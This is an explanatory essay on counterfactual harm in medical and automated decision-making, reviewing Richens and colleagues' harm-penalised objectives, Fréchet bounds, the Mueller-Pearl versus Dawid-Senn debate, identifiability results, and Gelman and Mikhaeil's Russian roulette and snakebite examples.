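The paper's second application uses real data. In *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, Crippa and Orsini (2016) pooled five clinical trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, in schizoaffective patients. Each trial compared at least two doses with a placebo and measured the improvement in symptoms on a standard 30-item scale. The pooled curve for the average improvement over placebo, at a dose of a milligrams a day, is

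0.937a − 1.156f(a)

where f(a) is a smooth function that bends the curve downward at higher doses. The curve peaks at 19.3 mg a day, with an improvement of 10.4 points, and then declines slightly.

Richens and colleagues turn this curve into a structural causal model by letting the two coefficients vary at random around those values, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10. Utility is the improvement in symptoms and the default is a dose of zero, so "harm" here means that the symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug, and does not include side effects.

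With λ = 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day, which lowers the harm by 78% and the effect by 0.9%. Richens and colleagues report that a lower dose can cut the harm by 90% from its level at 19.3 mg while reducing the effect by only 2%. By their formula, that dose is about 16.3 mg.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound because the harm was tiny to begin with. The formula gives about 0.005 points of harm at 19.3 mg, against an average improvement of 10.4. Cutting the harm by 90% removes less than 0.005 points and gives up about 0.2 points of improvement, which is why λ has to be so large before the dose changes much. Richens and colleagues defend a large λ by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

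The more serious problem is that the 0.005 comes from the noise that Richens and colleagues assumed. Nobody observed patients who did worse on the drug than they would have without it. There are three reasons to doubt the figure.

First, the variances of 0.03 and 0.10 in Crippa and Orsini's paper are squared standard errors. They measure uncertainty about the pooled average curve, not differences between patients. Running more trials would shrink both the variances and the "harm" without changing how any patient responds to the drug.

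Second, Richens and colleagues treat the two coefficients as independent, for simplicity. Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05, so errors in one coefficient tend to offset errors in the other. Including this covariance reduces the standard deviation at 19.3 mg from about 3.9 points to 1.7. The harm is then practically zero, and a λ of 100 would leave the dose at 19.3 mg.

Third, the model has a term for the remaining variation between patients, but it assumes that each patient has the same value of this term at every dose, so the term cancels out of the harm. Within each group in the trials, the standard deviation of the outcomes was between 18 and 29 points. If it is 24 and a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are independent, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 9 points. The trial results are therefore compatible with a harm of 0.005 points and with one nearly two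 thousand times larger, depending on how we assume a patient's two potential outcomes are related.

The estimate of the best dose has also changed since then. In *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, Furukawa, Lin and colleagues (2026) pooled 12 aripiprazole trials with 3,228 participants. They found that the effect levels off at 8–12 mg a day and reaches 95% of its maximum at 10.2 mg, although other settings for the curve put the plateau anywhere from 10 to 20 mg. If their main estimate is right, a doctor has good reason to prescribe much less than 19.3 mg even without a penalty for harm, since the higher dose adds very little benefit. The earlier aripiprazole study is a useful worked example of the method, but it isn't evidence about how to dose the drug.

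### Objectives that look only at what happened

Richens and colleagues argue that no objective of the kind they call *factual* reliably avoids harm. A factual objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that actually occurred, so it doesn't require the modelling described above. For example, if treatment 2 kills allergic patients, a program with a factual objective could score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1.

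By their modest standard, an action is needlessly harmful ("strictly harmful" in their terms) if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The treatment in the previous section that killed 19 patients but had an 81% survival rate is not needlessly harmful, because the extra survivor counts as a gain in expected utility. An objective is needlessly harmful in an environment if a policy that maximises it there may choose a needlessly harmful action.

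An agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility never chooses a needlessly harmful action, in any environment and for any λ above zero (Theorem 2). This follows almost directly from the definitions. If one action has at least as much expected utility as another and less expected harm, it has a higher penalised score, so the agent will not choose the more harmful one. The agent may still refuse an option that plainly improves someone's chances, which is a separate objection to harm penalties.

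Theorems 3 and 4 are about changes in the environment that may affect how actions lead to outcomes but leave the user's utility and the agent's objective the same. Both theorems assume that the outcome matters as well as the action, meaning that for any two of the actions considered, the best result of either is better than the worst result of the other. This rules out, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

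By Theorem 3, some such change makes maximising the user's own expected utility needlessly harmful. The proof constructs an environment where this happens, using the default action and one other. Each action leads to either its best or its worst possible result, independently of the other, with probabilities that make their expected utilities equal. The bet with two separate coins is an environment like this, with $25 of harm for no gain.

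An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between these two bets, so it may take either the harmful one or the default. Such an agent can be needlessly harmful only when there is an exact tie, because otherwise its chosen action has more expected utility than any alternative. The paper's abstract says that standard algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain shifts, which is a stronger claim than Theorem 3 proves.

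Theorem 4 covers every factual objective, and its proof is more interesting. It needs the default and two other actions. Suppose that the default pays $100 if coin A lands heads, action 1 pays $100 if coin B does, and action 2 pays $100 if coin C does. If all three coins are independent, both actions do $25 of harm. Now consider two altered environments:

| Environment | Harm of action 1 | Harm of action 2 | Needlessly harmful choice |
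|---|---|---|---|
| Coin B always lands opposite to coin A | $50 | $25 | Action 1 |
| Coin B always lands the same way as coin A | $0 | $25 | Action 2 |

Each bet still pays $100 half the time in both environments, so under a factual objective each action's score is the same in one environment as in the other. If action 1 scores higher than action 2, the objective leads to the wrong choice in the first environment, and if action 2 scores higher, it leads to the wrong choice in the second. If the two actions tie, it may lead to the wrong choice in either.

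The general proof does the same thing with the best and worst results of each action, and changes only how the results of action 1 are paired with those of the default. If the two actions do different amounts of harm, the proof replaces the more harmful one with a random choice between it and the default, with the odds set to make the harms equal. The argument also covers risk aversion, or any other rule that ranks actions by how often each outcome follows them, because those frequencies are the same in both environments.

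The theorem's wording leaves out an exception. In the proof, the agent must choose between the two non-default options. If the default is also available, an objective that rewards taking it is never needlessly harmful, because the default does zero harm by definition. A system that always took the default would be useless, but it would meet the paper's standard everywhere.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the aripiprazole model. A risk-averse objective usually leads to a dose below 19.3 mg, because the variance grows with the dose. They then add a source of noise that makes untreated patients vary widely but has less effect at higher doses. They write that the risk-averse dose is then both less effective and more harmful than 19.3 mg.

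Whether the risk-averse dose is more harmful than 19.3 mg depends on how we read their model. With a very large weight on risk, the chosen dose is about 16.7 mg. If we merge all the noise into one variable, as Theorem 5 requires, the harm is 0.14 points at 16.7 mg and 0.10 at 19.3 mg, as they say. If we keep the new noise as a separate variable, as they do in the equation, the harm is 0.56 points at 16.7 mg and 0.87 at 19.3 mg, so the risk-averse dose is less harmful. The spread of outcomes at every dose is the same under both readings.

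### What the theorems mean for real systems

Under Theorem 4, every factual objective goes wrong in some environment, but that environment may differ from one objective to another. Someone who knew that coin B had started landing opposite to coin A could write a new objective that favours action 2. In the paper's example, an AI assistant manages Alice's health and learns from feedback that penalises harmful actions. The theorem lets this assistant retrain after the environment changes, but not revise what its feedback rewards. Real developers do revise their objectives, but they would first have to notice the problem, which the outcome records would not reveal.

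The theorem also does not establish how likely the bad environments are or how much needless harm they would involve. It assumes an agent that exactly maximises its objective, which trained systems do only approximately.

Theorem 2's most important assumption is that the harm-penalised agent has the true causal model of every environment, including the new one. The two coin environments produce the same payouts for every bet, so the agent could not learn which environment it was in by retraining on those payouts. It chooses correctly because the causal model it was given specifies how the coins are related. The theorems therefore compare an agent that has this information with objectives that don't use it. They show that the information is necessary for avoiding needless harm, but not that a harm-averse agent could get it.

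Koch and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of utilities. When a utility depends on several potential outcomes, data on outcomes can determine its expected value only if the utility is additive, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. A harm penalty is not additive, because it counts the difference between two potential outcomes only when that difference is a loss.

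Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the true model is unlikely to be known in complex domains. They note that simulations are an exception, because a programmer can rerun one with the same noise and a different action. They also cite deep-learning systems that learn approximate causal models, such as one that generates scans of how the brain of a patient with multiple sclerosis would look without the disease. But an approximate model that fits all the outcome data can still be wrong about how the potential outcomes under different actions are related, as the dose study shows.

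They also suggest penalising the largest harm consistent with the data. When the only outcomes are survival and death, the share of patients harmed by a treatment cannot exceed either the share who would survive untreated or the share who die on the treatment. An agent that uses this upper limit in place of the true harm will never exceed its chosen ratio of harm to benefit. However, half of patients survive untreated and a fifth die on each of treatments 1 and 2, so the limit is 0.2 for both and the agent is again indifferent between them.

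## A drug trial that cannot show who was harmed

Treatments 1 and 2 have the same upper limit on harm because a trial measures only survival rates, and theirs are the same. The difference in survival rates between the treated and untreated groups gives the average effect. Each patient is in only one group, so the trial shows how many people survive with the treatment and how many survive without it, but not whether the same people would survive in both cases.

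Every patient belongs to one of four types, which statisticians call *principal strata*. Let h be the share of patients the treatment harms, those who would survive untreated but die if treated. If 50% of patients would survive untreated and 80% would survive treated, h determines the other three shares.

| Type | Untreated | Treated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Lives | Dies | h |
| Lives either way | Lives | Lives | 0.5 − h |
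| Saved | Dies | Lives | 0.3 + h |
| Dies either way | Dies | Dies | 0.2 − h |

The patients who would live untreated are the harmed and those who live either way, so these two shares add up to 0.5. The patients who would live on the treatment are the saved and those who live either way, so these two shares add up to 0.8. All four shares add up to 1. These three equations have four unknowns, so they don't determine h, the harmed share. But no share can be negative, so h must be between 0 and 0.2.

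More generally, if a share q survives untreated and a share p survives treated, then

max(0, q − p) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. The lower limit is the fall in survival, if there is one. Richens and colleagues suggested using the upper limit in place of the true harm.

The range from 0 to 0.2 includes both treatment 1, which harms nobody, and treatment 2, which harms one patient in ten in the model with hidden traits. A larger trial would estimate the 50% and the 80% more precisely but would not narrow the range. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions determine a single value for it, and *partly identified* if they only narrow it to a range. A trial identifies the average effect of a treatment but only partly identifies the share of people it harms.

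### Men and women who look the same in a trial

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argued that doctors can narrow this range with *observational data*, records of people who chose for themselves whether to take a drug. People who choose a drug may differ from people who avoid it. Mueller and Pearl use that difference as evidence, though it is also why trial statisticians usually distrust such data.

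The opening example is a drug trial in which 10% of patients die whether they get the drug or a placebo. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Now suppose that outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and everyone in both groups survives. The drug must then have some effect, because otherwise 10% of people would die whatever they chose. People must somehow be choosing the option that keeps them alive.

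Their main example is a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. A trial gives the drug to 1,000 women and 1,000 men and withholds it from another 1,000 women and 1,000 men. After the drug goes on sale, a survey follows 2,000 women and 2,000 men who choose for themselves whether to take it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial: survive without it | 21% | 21% |
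| Survey: choose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survive among those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survey: survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

In the trial, the drug raises survival by 27.9 percentage points for women and 28 for men. To find what share of people it saves, Mueller and Pearl use bounds that Jin Tian and Pearl published in 2000. Let p and q be the survival rates in the trial with and without the drug, and let s be the overall survival rate in the survey, which is 39.9% for women and 70% for men. The share saved is at least the largest lower limit in this table and at most the smallest upper limit.

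| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit: p − q | 0.279 | 0.28 |
| Lower limit: s − q | 0.189 | 0.49 |
| Lower limit: p − s | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Upper limit: p | 0.489 | 0.49 |
| Upper limit: 1 − q | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Upper limit: share who chose the drug and lived, or avoided it and died | 0.279 | 0.58 |
| Upper limit: p − q, plus the share who chose it and died, or avoided it and lived | 1 | 0.70 |

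The highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit on the share of patients saved are equal, so the share saved is exactly 0.279 for women and 0.49 for men. Subtracting the average effect from the share saved gives the share harmed, which is zero for women and 0.21 for men.

In the survey, every woman whom the drug would save either chose it and lived or avoided it and died. Only 27.9% of the women did one or the other, so the drug can save at most 27.9%. It raises women's survival by 27.9 percentage points, which is the share it saves minus the share it kills. It must therefore save exactly 27.9% of women and kill none.

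Among men, 21% would live if nobody took the drug, but 70% live when men choose for themselves whether to take it. Only men whom the drug saves can account for the increase, so it saves at least 49% of men. It cannot save more, because only 49% would live if they all took it. Every man who would live with the drug would therefore die without it, and the 21% who would live without it would all die if they took it.

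Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a real decision to make. They also give a quick test for harm. If a drug harms nobody, the survival rate among people who choose for themselves whether to take it must fall between the two survival rates in the trial. The women's rate of 39.9% falls in that range, but the men's rate of 70% does not, so the drug must harm some men.

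Their example also changes the *number needed to treat*, a common medical statistic for how many patients a doctor must treat to prevent one death. Researchers usually divide 1 by the average effect, which gives about 3.6 for these men. Mueller and Pearl instead divide 1 by the share of men the drug saves, which gives about 2. The drug does save about one man for every two treated, but it also kills some, so doctors must treat about 3.6 men for each *additional* survivor.

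### The same data without counterfactuals

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn (2023) called this approach "dangerously misguided". They defended the ordinary rule of giving each patient whichever option has the higher chance of recovery, given what the doctor knows about them. If the doctor knows only that the patient is a man, the rule is to treat him, and 49% of men treated this way survive.

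Suppose instead that the doctor treats only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. For men, 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21 = 0.63, so the doctor withholds the drug and only 21% survive. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. (Their paper swaps the figures for benefit and harm at this step, but the result is the same.) They chose the ratio of three, which corresponds to a harm aversion of λ = 2, as an illustration. Mueller and Pearl do not set a ratio in this example. With a ratio of two, the doctor would treat the men.

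Dawid and Senn also show that the survey can improve decisions without mentioning who would have lived otherwise. Their method groups the men in the trial by what they would have chosen if free to choose. The trial did not record this, but we can work out each group's results by subtraction, assuming that the trial and the survey cover similar men and that a man responds to the drug the same way in both.

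Of every 100 men who get the drug in the trial, 70 would have chosen it anyway. Men who choose the drug survive 70% of the time in the survey, so these 70 account for 49 survivors. But only 49 of the 100 survive, so the 30 who would have avoided the drug all die. Similarly, of every 100 men who go without the drug in the trial, 21 survive, and all of them are among the 30 who would have avoided it. The 70 who would have chosen it therefore all die.

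| Men who would | Share | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% | +70 points |
| Avoid the drug | 30% | 0% | 70% | −70 points |

A doctor who knows a man's preference should therefore follow it. This saves 70% of men, the most possible, because the other 30% die either way. Men in the survey had already reached the same survival rate by choosing for themselves. Mueller and Pearl had suggested raising survival to 70% by finding a biological marker of the men whom the drug would kill, but a man's own choice already serves as such a marker. For women, the same subtraction gives a positive average effect in both groups, so a doctor should treat them all.

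Sarvet and Stensrud argued that doctors could do without the concept of counterfactual harm, and Mueller and Pearl objected. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied that Mueller and Pearl's comparison was unfair because it used the men's choices in the counterfactual analysis but not in the analysis of average effects. They then proved a result about detecting harm, which means showing from the data that some harm must occur. With trial data alone, a counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when the average effect is negative. With a survey added, it detects harm exactly when the average effect is negative among those who would choose the treatment or among those who would avoid it. They concluded that counterfactual reasoning is never strictly necessary for detecting harm.

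This result answers Mueller and Pearl's claim that only their analysis could reveal the danger to men, but it does not settle how to decide. The two analyses agree on Treatment 2 only because neither can detect from trial data that it harms one patient in ten. If a man arrives unconscious and nobody knows what he would have chosen, Dawid and Senn would give him the drug, but a doctor with the same data who requires three units of benefit per unit of harm would not.

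The calculations for both men and women also depend on unusually convenient numbers. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the men in the survey were remarkably good at avoiding whichever option was certain to kill them. If 71% of the men who chose the drug had survived, instead of 70%, they would account for 49.7 survivors per 100 men given the drug in the trial, but only 49 survived. An analyst would have to conclude that the trial and the survey covered different kinds of men, or that the men responded differently in each. If 60% had survived, the share of men harmed would be anywhere from 14% to 21%. Dawid and Senn give another example with the same trial results but a less convenient survey, in which the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 12%.

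Real trials and surveys rarely cover the same kind of patient. Dawid and Senn cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, which compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The two halves followed nearly identical plans, yet their patients differed in important ways at the start, and outcomes for patients on lumiracoxib differed between the halves. A trial and a market survey would probably differ more. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote that taking part in a trial can change how patients respond and that trials recruit unusual patients, so combining the two kinds of data takes more elaborate methods than their example uses.

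### Unequal weights

Both sides accept that the share saved minus the share harmed equals the average effect. Someone who gives harm and benefit equal weight therefore needs only the two survival rates and will always agree with Dawid and Senn.

To see what unequal weights change, let y₁ be 1 if a patient would live on the treatment and 0 if she would die, and let y₀ be the same without it. She is saved if y₁(1 − y₀) is 1 and harmed if y₀(1 − y₁) is 1. If harm counts 1 + λ times as much as benefit, her net benefit from treatment is

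y₁(1 − y₀) − (1 + λ)y₀(1 − y₁) = y₁ − (1 + λ)y₀ + λy₁y₀

The product y₁y₀ depends on both potential outcomes together and drops out only if λ is zero. Its average is the share of patients who live with or without the drug, and a trial cannot identify that share. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) describes Mueller and Pearl's approach as a generalisation of the standard rule, in which λ is the degree of harm aversion.

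In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) studied how to choose treatments when the weights are unequal. If treatment itself costs nothing, the gain from treating a group of similar patients is

CATE − λ × share harmed

For a drug that raises survival from 50% to 80%, the gain is 0.3 − λh, with h between 0 and 0.2. If λ is below 1.5, the gain is positive for every possible h, and the doctor can treat without knowing how many people the drug harms. If λ is above 1.5, the gain may be negative.

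Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with the uncertain cases by minimising the largest possible loss compared with another policy, so the answer depends on which policy they compare against. Suppose λ is 2, so that the gain from treating everyone is between −0.1 and 0.3. Compared with never treating, treating everyone could lose 0.1, so the choice is not to treat. Compared with always treating, withholding the drug could lose 0.3, so the choice is to treat. They also compare against an ideal policy that takes the true share harmed into account. Treating could then lose 0.1 and not treating could lose 0.3, so the choice is again to treat, but it would change if λ rose above 3.

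They applied the method to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into a patient's heart to diagnose problems. The resulting rules varied substantially with the weight given to harm and with the comparison policy. Sarvet and Stensrud object that minimising the largest loss is only one of several ways to handle the uncertainty. An analyst could instead maximise the lowest possible utility, or assign probabilities to the possible values of the share harmed. These methods can lead to different decisions, so choosing among them adds a subjective step. A doctor who maximises expected survival has to decide that only survival counts, but does not have to take this extra step.

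### Which objectives the data can settle

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, worked out exactly which objectives avoid this problem. They use losses, so lower is better. A loss may depend on the decision d, on the person's observed features x, and on the whole list y of potential outcomes, one for each option. They call it *additive* if

loss(d, y, x) = c(y, x) + Σ wₖ(d, yₖ, x)

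where the sum runs over the options k. Each term wₖ depends on the decision and on only one potential outcome. The term c may combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare two policies.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that the loss is bounded and that each person's observed outcome is their potential outcome under the option they received. It also assumes that people with any given features have some chance of receiving each option, and that among people with the same features, the option received is unrelated to their potential outcomes. A well-run randomised trial meets these last two conditions. Under these assumptions, the data identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. The data identify the expected loss of every policy if and only if the loss can be written in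 the additive form with c equal to zero.

A harm penalty fails the condition because of the product y₁y₀, which counts only if the doctor treats. No statistical method can get around this using the same data, but further assumptions can. For yes-or-no outcomes, Koch and Imai prove that every loss is additive if we can order the options so that nobody does worse with a later option than with an earlier one. With two options, this amounts to assuming that the treatment harms nobody, which assumes away the question of who was harmed.

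When there are only two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on the decision and what actually happens. So for someone choosing between a drug and no drug, either the data cannot determine how their objective ranks policies, or an ordinary loss would have given the same ranking.

With three or more options, some counterfactual objectives can be identified from data even though ordinary losses cannot, in general, represent them. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. The judge wants to avoid unnecessary harshness, such as detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. A penalty for this depends on the decision and one potential outcome, so crime rates under supervision are enough to estimate it. The judge may also want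 an extra penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. But the data cannot identify this penalty, because it depends on two potential outcomes of the same person.

### Estimating a range, and keeping harm below a limit

Even when the data cannot identify the share of people harmed, an analyst can narrow the range of possible values by recording more about each person. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studied the "fraction negatively affected" by a change, such as a new version of a website. If half of users click with each version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of all users to stop clicking and the other half to start.

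Kallus applies the Fréchet bounds within each group of people who share the same observed features, and then averages over the groups:

average of max(0, −CATE) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ average of min(q, 1 − p)

Here q is the group's own rate of a good outcome without the change, and p is its rate with the change. Kallus proves that these bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no method could narrow them without more data or further assumptions.

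Suppose a blood test divides our patients into two equal groups. In one group, survival rises from 95% to 98% with treatment, and in the other it rises from 5% to 62%. The overall survival rates are still 50% and 80%, but the treatment can harm at most 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, so the upper limit on the overall share harmed falls from 20% to 3.5%. If survival instead fell from 90% to 70% in one group and rose from 10% to 90% in the other, between 10% and 20% of all patients would be harmed. The trial would prove that the treatment harms some people, but a doctor could also see from the average effects that the first group should not have it.

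Once each group gets the treatment that is better for it on average, the data can never prove that anyone would have done better on the other treatment. Kallus shows that the lower limit on the fraction of people harmed in this way is always zero. The upper limit is usually above zero, in which case the data cannot rule out such harm either.

Other researchers have built a limit on harm into the choice of policy. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defined such a limit in terms of the four types of patient and proposed a new upper bound to go with it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) aims to guarantee that the chance of treating and harming the next patient stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The method tries to find the patients whom the treatment could harm and leave them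 untreated, because treating a random 5% of patients would also meet the guarantee but would help very few people.

Guarding against the worst case can lower overall survival. A doctor who knows only that 50% of patients survive without the drug and 80% survive with it has to allow for the possibility that the drug harms 20% of patients. To limit harm to no more than 5%, the doctor can treat at most a quarter of them, and overall survival is then 57.5% instead of 80%. If the drug is really treatment 1, which harms nobody, the limit leads to 22.5 more deaths per hundred patients and prevents no harm.

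### Should a decision depend on something nobody can observe?

Dawid and Senn think better bounds would not help, because doctors should not be using the share of patients harmed. Sarvet and Stensrud object on practical grounds that patients almost never learn which of the four types they belonged to, so nobody can check by direct observation whether a policy that aims to avoid counterfactual harm is working. A hospital that replaced treatment 2 with treatment 1 would see the same number of deaths as before. A regulator could check the survival rates that an automated system achieves, but would have to trust its figures for harm or argue about the causal model that produced them. Such figures can depend heavily on the assumptions made, as with the aripiprazole estimates, which varied by a factor of nearly two thousand depending on one assumption.

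This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for harm, but a weaker reason to ignore harm altogether. Dawid and Senn argue that it is pointless to imagine what we would do with information we don't have. If a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has some trait, averaging over the possible answers just gives back the survival rate the doctor started with. This is true if only survival counts. But if harm has extra weight, the average also includes the product of the two potential outcomes, so knowing the survival rate is not enough. Dawid and Senn's argument therefore works only if actual outcomes are all that matter, which is what the two sides disagree about.

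Dawid and Senn object on ethical grounds that counterfactual rules lead to fewer recoveries, and Sarvet and Stensrud likewise write that, in general, more people will die. But this is true of any objective that counts something besides survival. Koch and colleagues point out that an ordinary utility which subtracts the cost of treatment will also choose the option with lower survival if the cost is high enough, and few people think doctors should ignore pain or cost. The objection is much stronger against a large weight on harm. With a ratio of three, 280 more men out of every 1,000 die in Mueller and Pearl's example, and treatment would have more than doubled each man's chance of living, as judged before his type was known. The objection doesn't apply when two treatments have the same survival rate and harm only breaks the tie.

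Supporters of the counterfactual approach also appeal to the law, where the test is often whether a patient would have been well "but for" what the doctor did. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that if courts require certainty, survival rates are enough, because harm is certain only when the patient was sure to live without the treatment and sure to die with it. But in most civil cases, American courts require only that harm be more likely than not. If survival is 90% without a treatment and 30% with it, the treatment harms between 60% and 70% of patients, so a court could find harm more likely than not for a patient chosen at random. If the rates were 70% and 30%, the share harmed would be between 40% and 70%, and survival rates alone would not show whether harm was more likely than not.

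Some experiments could reveal the share harmed. In the model behind treatment 2, patients die on the drug if they are allergic to it and live if they are not. Suppose researchers develop a test for the allergy and repeat the trial, recording each patient's test result. Among allergic patients, 50% live untreated and none live on treatment 2, so it harms half of them. All the other patients live on the drug, so it harms none of them. Since a fifth of patients are allergic, the trial would show that the drug harms 10% of all patients.

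The test would also make the disagreement about treatment 2 much less important. Doctors would give treatment 2 to the 80% of patients who are not allergic, and all of them would live. They would give treatment 1 to the other 20%, and 80% of those patients would live. Overall survival would rise to 96%, and a doctor who cared only about survival would make the same choice as one who also cared about harm. Mueller and Pearl want researchers to look for such markers, and Dawid and Senn agree that measuring a useful patient trait leads to better decisions.

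But such a marker may not exist. Dawid, whom Sarvet and Stensrud quote, asks what we could learn about the real world from a principal stratum if it corresponds to no real trait of the patient. If an allergy decides who dies, each patient belongs to one of the four types, even if no one can tell which. But a patient may not belong to any type if the outcome depends on chance events in her body after the doctor has acted.

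## Russian roulette and a snakebite antidote: does it matter whose risk it is?

The medical researcher Andrew Vickers made this point about chance with coins, in an exchange that Gelman (2021) published as *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference*. In his example, everyone tosses two coins and dies if either lands heads. Taking away one coin lowers the risk of death from 75% to 50%. But everyone is alike, and whether they live depends only on the tosses, so people can't be divided into those who respond to losing a coin and those who don't.

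Gelman and Mikhaeil later replaced the coins with guns and turned the example into an argument about harm, which the journal *Biometrika* published in 2025.

### A rule that refuses the safer gun

The rule they criticise comes from Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Starting Small*, a paper on what doctors should conclude from small trials. If a treatment would save s people out of n and kill k of them, the value of giving it to everyone is

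(½s − k) / n

and the value of giving it to nobody is the same number with the opposite sign. The rule therefore recommends a treatment only if it saves more than two people for each one it kills, which corresponds to a harm aversion of λ = 1. Christy and Kowalski reason that giving people an unsafe treatment is worse than withholding one that works. In a trial of vitamin C for 28 patients with sepsis, their best guess was that the treatment would save 21 and kill 7. That is three to one, so it passes.

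Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver that holds one bullet. The player may switch to a seven-chamber revolver that also holds one bullet. The two cylinders spin independently.

| Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun | Probability | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | None |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | Kills the player |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | Saves the player |
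| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | None |

Under the rule, the value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player should keep the six-chamber gun. Yet switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7 and does nothing else. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this result makes no sense.

The refusal to switch doesn't depend on an extreme weight for harm. Switching offers six chances of rescue for every five of death, a ratio of 1.2, so any λ above 0.2 leads to a refusal. The harm-averse agent that Richens and colleagues proposed would also refuse if its causal model gave each cylinder its own noise. For two independent gambles, the ratio of benefit to harm equals the odds of dying in the old gamble divided by the odds of dying in the new one. The odds of dying with six chambers are 1 to 5, so an agent that requires more than two units of benefit per unit of harm would switch only if the new odds of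 dying were below 1 to 10. An agent that weighs harm exactly twice as heavily as benefit would refuse a gun with ten chambers and be indifferent to one with eleven.

Gelman and Mikhaeil also try counting the chance as part of the treatment. The player then receives either a bullet, which always kills, or an empty chamber, which never does, and the guns differ only in how often they deliver a bullet. Moving the randomness from the outcome to the treatment leaves the answer at −1/21, as long as the rule compares the results before averaging over the spins.

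### Averaging over the spin first

We can avoid the problem by valuing only whether the player lives. Gelman and Mikhaeil consider this solution too easy, because it discards the principle of doing no harm that motivated the rule. They keep the unequal weights and change the potential outcomes instead. In the usual model, each player has one definite outcome under each gun, though nobody knows what it is. In their model, the outcome under each gun is random, and its utility is the probability of survival. They call these random outcomes *stochastic potential outcomes*.

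Every player then has a utility of 5/6 with the old gun and 6/7 with the new one. Switching makes nobody worse off, so the extra weight on harm does not apply. The value of switching is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84, so the rule allows it.

Causal inference usually relies on the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, which has two parts. The first is that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. The second is that a treatment has no hidden versions, so a given person would have the same outcome however they came to receive it. In this solution, Gelman and Mikhaeil drop the second part for treatments like roulette, where the procedure is the same every time but the result varies. They point out that the statistician Jerzy Neyman and two colleagues allowed for this kind of variation in 1935, under the name "technical errors".

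The choice between fixed and random potential outcomes is a matter of convenience for anyone who values only what actually happens, because the averages are the same. It matters when utility also depends on what might have happened. In a simple example from Gelman and Mikhaeil, winning $100 is worth 1 and uncertainty takes 10% off the value of any lottery. A 60% chance of $100 is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. We can also reach a 60% chance in two stages, with an even chance of $100 and an even chance of a second lottery that pays $100 one time in five. The second lottery is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the whole gamble is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.531. It is worth less because the penalty for uncertainty applies twice. Such a utility may describe some people well, but it violates the axioms of standard decision theory, and the values it assigns depend on how we divide up the uncertainty.

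After reading the roulette paper, Ang Yu suggested another way to describe its solution, and Gelman (2026) published their discussion in the blog post *Stochastic potential outcomes*. Yu calls the pistol the intervention and the bullet the treatment, and averages over bullets to find what each pistol is worth to each player. Yu thinks the two descriptions differ only in their labels, and Gelman agreed. Gelman also wrote on the blog that utilities that depend on outcomes that never occurred can make sense as psychology, but not as a standard for institutional decisions.

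### The same numbers from people's genes

Gelman and Mikhaeil do not reject the rule for every case. They imagine a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The current antidote works perfectly except in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works perfectly except in the one-seventh who have a different condition, and the two conditions are statistically independent. Doctors must give everyone the same antidote.

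Of every 42 patients, seven die with the current antidote and six with the new one, but five of those six would have lived with the current one. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, so the rule again gives −1/21 and favors keeping the current antidote. One more patient in every 42 dies as a result. This time Gelman and Mikhaeil think refusing to switch may be defensible.

They argue that the two cases differ in what the probabilities describe. If a person could play roulette many times, the result would vary from game to game, whereas a patient with the genetic condition would die every time. They also connect the snakebite case with the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer, but different, people. One reason for refusing to divert it is that such social engineering reduces people's control over their own lives. That reason does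 not apply to roulette, because switching guns "does not harm any identifiable patient".

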